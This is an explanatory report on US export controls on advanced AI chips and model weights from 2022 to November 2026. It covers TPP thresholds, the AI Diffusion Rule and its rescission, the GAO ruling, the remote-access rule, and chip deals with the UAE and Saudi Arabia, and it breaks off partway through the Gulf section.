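# US export controls on AI chips and model weights since 2024: from the AI Diffusion Rule to the remote-access rule of November 2026

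## What US chip controls cover and how the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

The United States uses export controls to limit which countries and companies can obtain the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Under these controls, a seller needs the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules for commercial goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the authority to issue them.

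The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed controls specifically on AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. BIS later justified the controls on the grounds that advanced chips, and the AI that runs on them, can speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, support the development of weapons of mass destruction, and power surveillance systems that violate human rights (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

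The government has found it much harder to settle how widely to apply the controls. Since January 2025 it has published a rule requiring licences for shipments worldwide, declined to enforce that rule, and opened a route for selling some chips to China under conditions. In November 2026 it added controls that depend on who uses a chip's computing power after the chip reaches its destination.

### How the rules define and measure an advanced AI chip

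BIS keeps a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. Some servers belong under a different entry because they have a second function, such as encrypting data. Extra paragraphs ending in ".z" keep such products under the chip controls. The November 2026 rule applies to all of these items and to the related software and technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

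Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. BIS created an export control entry for some of them, 4E091, in January 2025 and deleted it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Manufacturers count this as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the figure on a data sheet normally already includes the factor of 2. The TPP is then the advertised operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

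Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip on sale since 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP

The H100 performs only about half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit operations, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both. A manufacturer therefore can't change a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision. The formula ignores the doubled 8-bit rate that Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so its TPP is the same.

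A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, and an H100's TPP is more than three times that. Smaller chips can also fall under it because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without that measure, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more small, efficient chips.

Two much larger figures refer to whole installations or orders:

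- The November 2026 rule requires a licence where a data centre gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Dividing by 15,832 gives 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750 H100s or H200s.
- The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained a yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP for small orders, which comes to about 1,700 of the same chips.

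Because these limits are set in terms of computing power, they allow fewer chips as chips become more powerful. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them add up to 12 million TPP.

### Exports, reexports and chips made in Taiwan

Under the EAR, an export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, such as a California supplier shipping a server to Singapore. A reexport takes the item from one foreign country to another, as when the Singaporean buyer sends the server on to Malaysia. An in-country transfer changes the end user or the end use within a single foreign country, as when the Malaysian owner sells the server to another company in Malaysia. A Malaysian company that has never dealt with an American supplier may therefore need the US government's permission to sell its own servers within Malaysia.

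Shipments of the same chip to the same final buyer can fall under different license review policies. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to ship an H200 from the United States to a user in China can qualify for review on its merits. If the chip ships from a third country instead, BIS applies a presumption of denial.

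Renting a chip's computing power, usually called remote access, fits none of these definitions well, because the chip stays where it is. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and treats the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to it.

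Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of them in Taiwan. A chip shipped from Taiwan straight to a data centre in Malaysia never enters the United States. BIS can still control that chip under the foreign direct product rule, which makes certain foreign-made goods "subject to the EAR" because they depend on American technology.

The rule has two conditions. First, the item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a factory in which a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every leading chip meets this condition because advanced chip factories depend on American design software and production machines. The second condition concerns where the item is going or who it is for.

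BIS has written several versions of the rule, which differ mostly in that second step. The version for advanced AI chips now covers every destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists this worldwide reach among the few parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. Another version applies to certain customers on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the list and attached a foreign direct product rule to the listing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foreign foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, then needed a BIS licence before sending chips to these parties.

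A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### Country groups, licence requirements and exceptions

Whether a shipment subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the parties and the use. For example, a Taiwanese-made H100 bound for a French company's data centre in France is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no licence.

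The EAR sort destination countries into lettered groups, and one country can belong to several. Group A consists largely of partners in international export-control arrangements. Group D lists countries of concern, with numbered columns for different reasons, such as national security in D:1 and missile technology in D:4. D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, matters most for AI chips. The Vanguard USA report, again citing TechCrunch, lists 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China here includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau separately because BIS extended the October 2022 controls to it in January 2023, citing its status as a Special Administrative Region of China and the risk that goods would move on from there to the mainland. The "restricted countries" of the chip controls are the D:5 countries and Macau.

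When an export requires a licence, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for a decision. A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR that lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying, although some exceptions require a notification or a report. BIS can therefore tighten a control by withdrawing exceptions, without changing the licence requirement. It can also approve a company in advance as a validated end user, so that the company can receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment.

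An exclusion has a similar effect but is legally different, because the licence requirement never applies. For instance, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent from this requirement if the seller files monthly reports.

The EAR set a standard of review for the license applications that reach BIS. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its facts. Neither standard guarantees an outcome. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, it predicted about 100 more applications a year because it expected companies to be more likely to apply when denial was not presumed.

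### The rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024

BIS issued its October 2022 controls as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect at once and is open to public comment afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first, so chip policy can change within days.

The 2022 rule limited China's ability to buy the best chips and to build the capacity to replace them. It created the entries for advanced computing chips and for computers that contain them, and it restricted goods for supercomputers in China. It also controlled certain chipmaking equipment and restricted support for Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, including support by American citizens and companies.

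The original test for a chip combined its computing speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that had slower links but kept most of the computing speed that matters for AI. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link-speed test with total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which brought both chips under control. The stated aim of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to further restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military. BIS also extended the licence requirement for chips from China and Macau to other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and a companion rule extended the requirement for manufacturing equipment to all of D:5.

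By then, companies had raised objections that are still part of the debate. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. Some commenters pointed out that Congress had said it preferred controls agreed with other countries. Others predicted that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products, which would both hurt US firms and weaken the controls. BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for an international agreement, and that its licensing policy would consider whether a buyer could easily replace the American item. This reply answers the first objection better than the second, because a flexible licensing policy matters little to a foreign firm that has already decided to avoid American parts.

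A smaller rule followed in April 2024, mostly to answer questions from industry. For example, it clarified that parts exported for eventual use in Chinese-built chipmaking equipment need a licence from the first shipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, 2024).

The December 2024 rule targeted what China would need to make its own AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rule's aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic semiconductor industry. The rule placed high-bandwidth memory under control as 3A090.c. This memory is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules to cover equipment and other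 items made outside the United States. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones.

The same rule refined the definition of an "advanced-node" chip, on which many of the factory controls depend. Logic chips, which do the computing, count as advanced if they are made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or if they use non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Flash memory, used in storage drives, counts as advanced if it has 128 layers or more (Holland & Knight, 2024). Working memory has a separate threshold.

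A foundry often cannot tell from a design what the finished chip will be used for or who will end up with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that problem in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 16 January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise.

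### Why the buyer's headquarters matters

A licence requirement that depends only on destination is easy to avoid. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, have the chips delivered there and use them as it would at home. Since 17 November 2023 the requirement has therefore also applied to any buyer, wherever located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so the requirement still applies if a holding company in Singapore sits between the buyer and its Chinese parent.

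For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this headquarters test from one part of the EAR to another, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It was then unclear for a time whether the older headquarters test still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which states that the test had applied all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) also traces the ambiguity to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able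 to acquire high-end chips there. Under the guidance, genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using and servicing the chips they had already installed until further notice.

The headquarters test covered chips "for an entity" from a restricted country, but it did not expressly cover a Chinese company that rented time on someone else's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips. The November 2026 rule extends the test to rented computing power.

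### Six changes since January 2025

Before settling on that rule, the Commerce Department considered a return to worldwide licensing. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule, called "AI Action Plan Implementation". According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. The department withdrew it on 13 March, as Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters. An administration official described the discussions as preliminary.

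On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order gives the new term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI and does not require agencies to revise older regulations. The phrase "advanced SI semiconductors" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore means advanced AI chips.

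| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule, which sets up worldwide licensing by country tier and a control on some model weights. | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | BIS announces the rescission of the Diffusion Rule, but the text stays in the EAR. | Holland & Knight |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. | Bureau of Industry and Security |
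| 13 March 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws its draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule. | Freifeld |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters test of 2023 still applies worldwide. | Crowell & Moring |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds a licence requirement for five countries and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. | Bureau of Industry and Security |

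## The case for worldwide licensing by country tier: the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to every foreign destination. Even an H100 bound for a French company's data centre in France would have needed a licence or a licence exception. The rule sorted countries into three groups, which determined how easily a buyer could meet the requirement.

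BIS issued the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. Most of its obligations were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Three paragraphs of security guidelines for data centres had a later deadline, 365 days after publication, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) described the rule as the product of a broad interagency process, even though its timing suggests haste.

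### Three groups of countries

The regulatory text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 partner destinations besides the United States. Ten belong to the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. If a company and its ultimate parent were both based in these places, the company could receive any number of chips under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization.

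The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the partner group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced AI models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's chips reached a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. If a shipment to a partner country did not fit the exception, BIS would review the licence application with a presumption of approval.

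The restricted countries were at the other end. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for exports to them or to any company headquartered there, as it already did for the most powerful chips.

Every other country fell into the middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the group at about 120 countries. The group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, Austria and Portugal. Buyers in these countries could get licences, but only up to a limit.

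Two other exceptions kept the worldwide requirement from stopping ordinary trade. One let private companies outside the restricted countries receive chips to develop, manufacture or store products for later delivery, so a server factory in Mexico could continue operating. The factory had to record how many chips entered and left. The other exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the processors in gaming computers.

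### Country caps, small orders and approved companies

The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would count only the chips it had licensed to a country since the start of 2025. It would presume approval until the total reached the cap, then apply a policy of denial. All buyers in a country shared the cap, so a large licence for one company left less for the others.

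A government could double its country's cap to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 chips) by giving the United States formal assurances. The rule included a list for countries that did so. That list was still empty in BIS's *Part 740*, the official text of the licence exceptions, as of 7 December 2025.

The Low Processing Performance exception covered small orders. A buyer outside the restricted countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, explains that this quantity is well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

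For larger projects, the rule created two kinds of validated end user for data centres. Neither needed a licence for each shipment, and their chips did not count towards a country's cap because BIS counted only licensed chips.

Universal validated end users were companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, such as the large American cloud providers. A single approval let them build data centers in many countries, provided they gave BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

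National validated end users could be headquartered anywhere except the restricted countries, but needed separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. BIS could impose extra conditions depending on the location, and could ask the host government for assurances first. The White House said at the time that such a company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. If one company owned the chips and another ran the data centre, both needed approval.

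### A 60,000-chip data centre in Poland

Suppose a Polish company had planned in early 2025 to build a data centre with 60,000 H100s. At 15,832 TPP each, the chips would total about 950 million TPP, 160 million over the national cap. The company would still have had several ways to proceed.

| Route | Limit, in H100s | Enough for 60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences under the standard country cap | About 49,900 for all Polish buyers, 2025 to 2027 | No |
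| The same, plus the exception for small orders | About 1,700 more a year, or 5,100 over three years | No, about 5,000 short |
| Licences under a doubled cap | About 99,800 for all Polish buyers | Yes |
| Approval as a national validated end user | About 320,000 over two years | Yes |
| Renting from a universal validated end user | 7% of that company's worldwide computing power | Only if it owns about 857,000 or more |

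The doubled cap would have depended on the Polish government, and this one data centre would have used 60% of it. The company's best option was therefore approval as a national validated end user, which depended mainly on its own security arrangements. Renting from an American cloud provider would have required one with at least about 857,000 chips, since 60,000 is 7% of that total.

Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, and 60,000 of them come to 2.16 billion TPP. That exceeds even the doubled cap, so the company would have needed validated status regardless of any agreement between its government and Washington.

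### The control on model weights

Training a model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but the resulting weights are a file that can be copied. The chip limits would lose much of their purpose if a company could train a model in a secure data centre and then copy the weights to a less secure one. The Diffusion Rule therefore added entry 4E091, the first US export control written specifically for AI model weights, to the control list.

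The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, its openly available 2024 model. If H100s sustain 40% of their peak 16-bit speed during training, 50,000 of them would need about two months to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the same rate, 1,700 would need nearly five years, which supports the official explanation for the small-order exception.

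The control applied only to closed weights, which a developer keeps to itself. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* summarises it as a control on the most advanced closed-weight models. Open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt because US export rules generally do not cover published information.

Open models also affected the threshold for closed ones. The entry did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and no open model was better, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would ordinarily no longer be controlled. The threshold could therefore rise without a new rule. The control protected only the lead that closed models had over open ones, and would cover nothing if open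 models caught up.

Exporting a controlled model's weights to any country required a licence. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country had an exception, provided they kept the weights in a facility that met the requirements of the three security paragraphs and was outside the restricted countries. For example, an American developer could have copied its weights to its own secure data centre in India, but could not have given them to an Indian company without a licence that BIS would probably refuse. Customers who used the model over the internet were unaffected, because they did not receive the weights.

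The control also covered models trained abroad. A new foreign direct product rule treated weights as subject to US rules if they came from a data centre equipped with controlled American chips, or with foreign-made chips subject to US rules. For example, an Indian company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed a US licence to send the weights to its own subsidiary in Brazil, and BIS would have presumed denial. Modifying a controlled model abroad did not remove the control.

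A cloud provider that rented out computing power to train a controlled model for a company from outside the partner group was also supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. Under the rule, a provider that didn't ask might be helping the customer break the law.

The November 2026 rule deleted entry 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. No entry on the control list now requires a licence for the weights of a closed model as such, however capable the model is. Embargoes, the Entity List and other general restrictions still apply, but selling weights to a commercial customer in a country such as India needs no US licence. Weights trained abroad are no longer subject to US rules simply because they were trained on chips that were. The security conditions on storing weights are also gone, so protection against theft is largely left to each developer.

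The new rule limits how much computing power companies from restricted countries can rent for training, but that limit doesn't cover existing weights, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. BIS had never enforced the control on weights, though, so deleting it did not reduce protection in practice.

### Keeping the largest data centres in trusted countries

The rule's designers wanted to limit adversaries' access to the inputs for advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The reason for the second aim is that a government has legal power over data centres on its territory and can demand data from an operator, seize machines or let another country's companies use them. The United States can then refuse further shipments, but it can't get the chips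 back. If advanced AI becomes as important to military power as BIS expects, the location of the largest data centres will matter for decades.

The caps were a loose way of achieving this. A country in the middle group that used its full allowance of 50,000 H100s could still have trained a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in about two months. But the caps could have stopped those countries from keeping up as the largest data centres grew to several hundred thousand chips, unless their companies accepted American security conditions.

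The main objection was commercial. In January 2025, before the rule came out, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that such limits would arbitrarily restrict American sales and hand the global market to foreign competitors. After the rule was published, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, argued that it would squander America's technological lead without making the country safer. The law-firm alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes "considerable pushback" from US allies as well as the American AI industry.

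Defenders of the rule have a good reply for the short term. In early 2025 customers wanted more of Nvidia's best chips than it could supply, so if a cap had stopped a middle-group buyer from getting a chip, Nvidia would probably have sold it to someone else. China's chipmakers also had few chips to spare for export. On those facts, a cap would change where American chips went more than how many Nvidia sold.

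The reply is weaker over a longer period. A government planning its computing needs ten years ahead has to consider what happens when it reaches the cap, and it may pay for an alternative supplier well before then. The objection matters more the sooner Chinese companies can offer comparable chips in quantity.

### Using access to chips as leverage for security

Foreign companies and governments wanted American chips badly enough that Washington could attach conditions to their export. Under the rule, a government that gave assurances got double the chips, and a company that secured its data centres could avoid the country cap. Developers from partner countries could move their model weights abroad if they stored them safely. A company in a middle-group country therefore had a commercial reason to invest in security even if its government gave no assurances.

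The Trump administration thought the rule would damage relations with the countries in the middle group. Its May 2025 announcement said the rule would have undermined US diplomacy and burdened companies with regulatory requirements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The diplomatic objection is easy to understand, because a German company could buy chips without limit while a Polish competitor faced a national cap, even though both countries belong to the European Union and NATO.

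The rule's defenders can point out that the groups were not permanent and that a well-run Polish company could avoid the cap through validated status. This answers the complaint about companies better than the complaint about governments, because Polish officials would still have had to explain why their country needed to earn treatment that Germany received automatically.

BIS could also require secure data centres as a condition of every large licence without capping how many chips a country may buy. The argument for adding caps is that a refusal is more credible when a published limit requires it, because foreign governments can lobby against refusals that are decided case by case. But a published cap also lets a government say exactly how many chips it is being denied.

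Nobody knows whether the leverage would have worked. No country appeared on the list for doubled caps, but BIS dropped the rule two days before most of its obligations began, so governments had little time or reason to negotiate.

### Stopping diversion before chips ship

Before the Diffusion Rule, a seller could send thousands of H100s to a buyer in Malaysia without applying to BIS, unless the seller had reason to think that the buyer belonged to a Chinese company or would pass the chips on. If the buyer was a front for a smuggler, American officials might learn of it only after the chips had disappeared. Under a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would have known the buyer's name and the size of any large order in advance. It could also have compared a country's total orders with the data centres that existed there.

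Critics replied that the rule would burden honest companies with a lot of paperwork. Under the new administration, BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted by Jenner & Block. Nvidia complained that it would even control technology found in ordinary gaming computers.

The complaint about gaming computers is weak. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card designed for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold, but the exception for chips outside data centres let sellers ship such cards to most of the world without a licence application. The broader complaint about complexity is stronger. To know whether it could ship, a seller had to establish the type of chip, the buyer's location and ownership, the buyer's purchases from other sellers that year and sometimes the remaining national allowance.

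The exceptions that reduced this burden also made diversion easier. Under the small-order exception, thirty front companies with no visible connection to each other could together have received about 51,000 H100s a year, more than one country's three-year cap. They would have had to certify their purchases, and BIS would have received notice of the larger shipments, but nobody would have had to approve the purchases.

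Some supporters of the rule saw this problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the administration in April 2025 to keep the rule but lower the small-order limit for middle-group countries. It also asked for more enforcement funding and more chips for those countries with secure data centres. A lower limit would have made front companies less useful, but it would also have sent more small orders to BIS for review, and licensing at the source stops diversion only if BIS has enough staff to check the applications.

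The Information Technology Industry Council also objected to how BIS made the rule. It wanted BIS to publish a proposal and consider comments before imposing any requirements. BIS instead issued an interim final rule and accepted comments until 15 May 2025, the day most of the obligations were due to begin, so companies would have had to comply before BIS could respond to the comments. The rule's Federal Register entry (BIS, 2025) records 67 comments.

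### The announcement of May 2025 and the eighteen months after it

The obligations never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The department promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement later.

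The worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on weights all stayed in the regulations, because a press release can't remove a regulation. The web version of the release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while a version dated a day earlier said, more accurately, that Commerce had "initiated" one.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies' work for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it. Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress or GAO.

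GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the rescission planned in the press release was not yet a rule, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, announced in the same release, was a rule, because it was already final and applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered.

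One of Commerce's two main arguments against this conclusion was that the press release only began a longer process and was not a final action. Commerce relied on a 2018 appeals court decision about when companies may challenge an agency in court. GAO replied that the test for a lawsuit does not determine what Congress may review. It also found that the instruction to enforcement staff was not a draft and that Commerce had not asked for comments on it.

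Commerce also argued that every agency may choose which violations to pursue. It cited earlier decisions in which GAO had agreed, including one about a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO distinguished that case because the policy had left people's legal duties unchanged, whereas Commerce was acting as if the duties at issue no longer existed. GAO compared Commerce's announcement to a press statement in which the credit union regulator told some credit unions that they no longer had to report their overdraft fee income. GAO had found that statement to be a rule as well.

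Commerce also weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". An internal instruction about priorities would not normally need that kind of justification. GAO's reasoning is persuasive here, since a company that would have needed a licence on 15 May 2025 could now ship without one only because of the announcement.

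Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and no valid action had excused companies from complying with it. Little changed in practice because, as Holland & Knight pointed out, GAO can't make BIS enforce anything. A company that shipped 5,000 H100s to Poland without a licence in the summer of 2026 was breaking the rule, and its protection was BIS's public promise not to enforce it, which BIS could withdraw.

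The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It removed the control on model weights, the exceptions for partner countries and small orders, and the validated end user programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight. It replaced the worldwide licence requirement with controls on particular destinations and on data centres that serve companies from restricted countries. In most of the old middle group, including Poland and India, local companies can once again make ordinary purchases of H100s without a licence, and no national cap applies.

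## The case for selling widely under conditions: export deals and the H200 rule

The Trump administration rejected caps on how many chips each country could buy. Apart from the withdrawn draft of early 2026, its policy was to sell American AI chips to as many acceptable buyers as possible and attach conditions to the largest and riskiest sales. It made agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, set up a programme to promote complete American AI systems abroad, and opened a route for selling the H200 to China.

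### The argument for selling American chips

Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's programming platform. To move a program to a Huawei chip, engineers have to rewrite the parts that depend on CUDA, test them and often accept slower performance until they have tuned the new version. CUDA also becomes more useful as more people use it, because they write tools for it and find bugs in it. Nvidia's case for exports begins with the claim that whoever supplies the most developers sets a standard that is hard to displace. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has often said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, so cutting them off pushes a large part of the field to write software for someone else's chips.

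Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle objected to the Diffusion Rule in a blog post, writing that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" (quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Commerce officials now make a similar argument. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies.

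David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, also argued in 2025 that if the United States refused to sell chips to a country, that country would turn to Huawei. On this view, Nvidia would lose the revenue, and Huawei would gain money for research and a new group of developers.

Supporters also see other countries' dependence on American chips as a source of leverage. A data centre that uses Nvidia chips needs software updates, replacement parts and eventually newer chips, and Washington can threaten to withhold all of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

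The last two arguments don't fit together easily. A customer that can readily buy a good Chinese chip has little to fear from an American cut-off, while one with no good alternative won't go to Huawei if it is refused. The best answer is that Chinese chips are a poor substitute now but may not be later, and selling American chips today deprives Chinese chipmakers of some of the customers and income that would help them improve. That answer depends on how fast they would improve anyway.

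The best example of leverage predates the new policy. In December 2023 Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, told the Financial Times that his company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 clearly valued American chips highly. But it made this choice while BIS was tightening its licensing, so the episode supports threatening to withhold chips at least as much as it supports selling them generously.

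### Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Buyers in both Gulf states still needed licences after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, because both countries were in Country Group D:4, which the older chip controls covered.

In May 2025 President Trump agreed an AI partnership with the UAE during a visit to the Gulf. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first Nvidia licences under the agreement after the UAE made plans to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar it invested at home. It is unclear how much of this would be new money, because the UAE had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

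The first large approvals for companies from the region came in November 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. If each GB300 counts as at least one B200, the calculation is:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP, or about 80,000 H100s

Each company therefore received permission for about 60% more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's standard cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed all licensed buyers in its country over three years. The old rule might still have allowed purchases this large, because G42 and Humain could have applied for validated status instead of relying on the standard cap.

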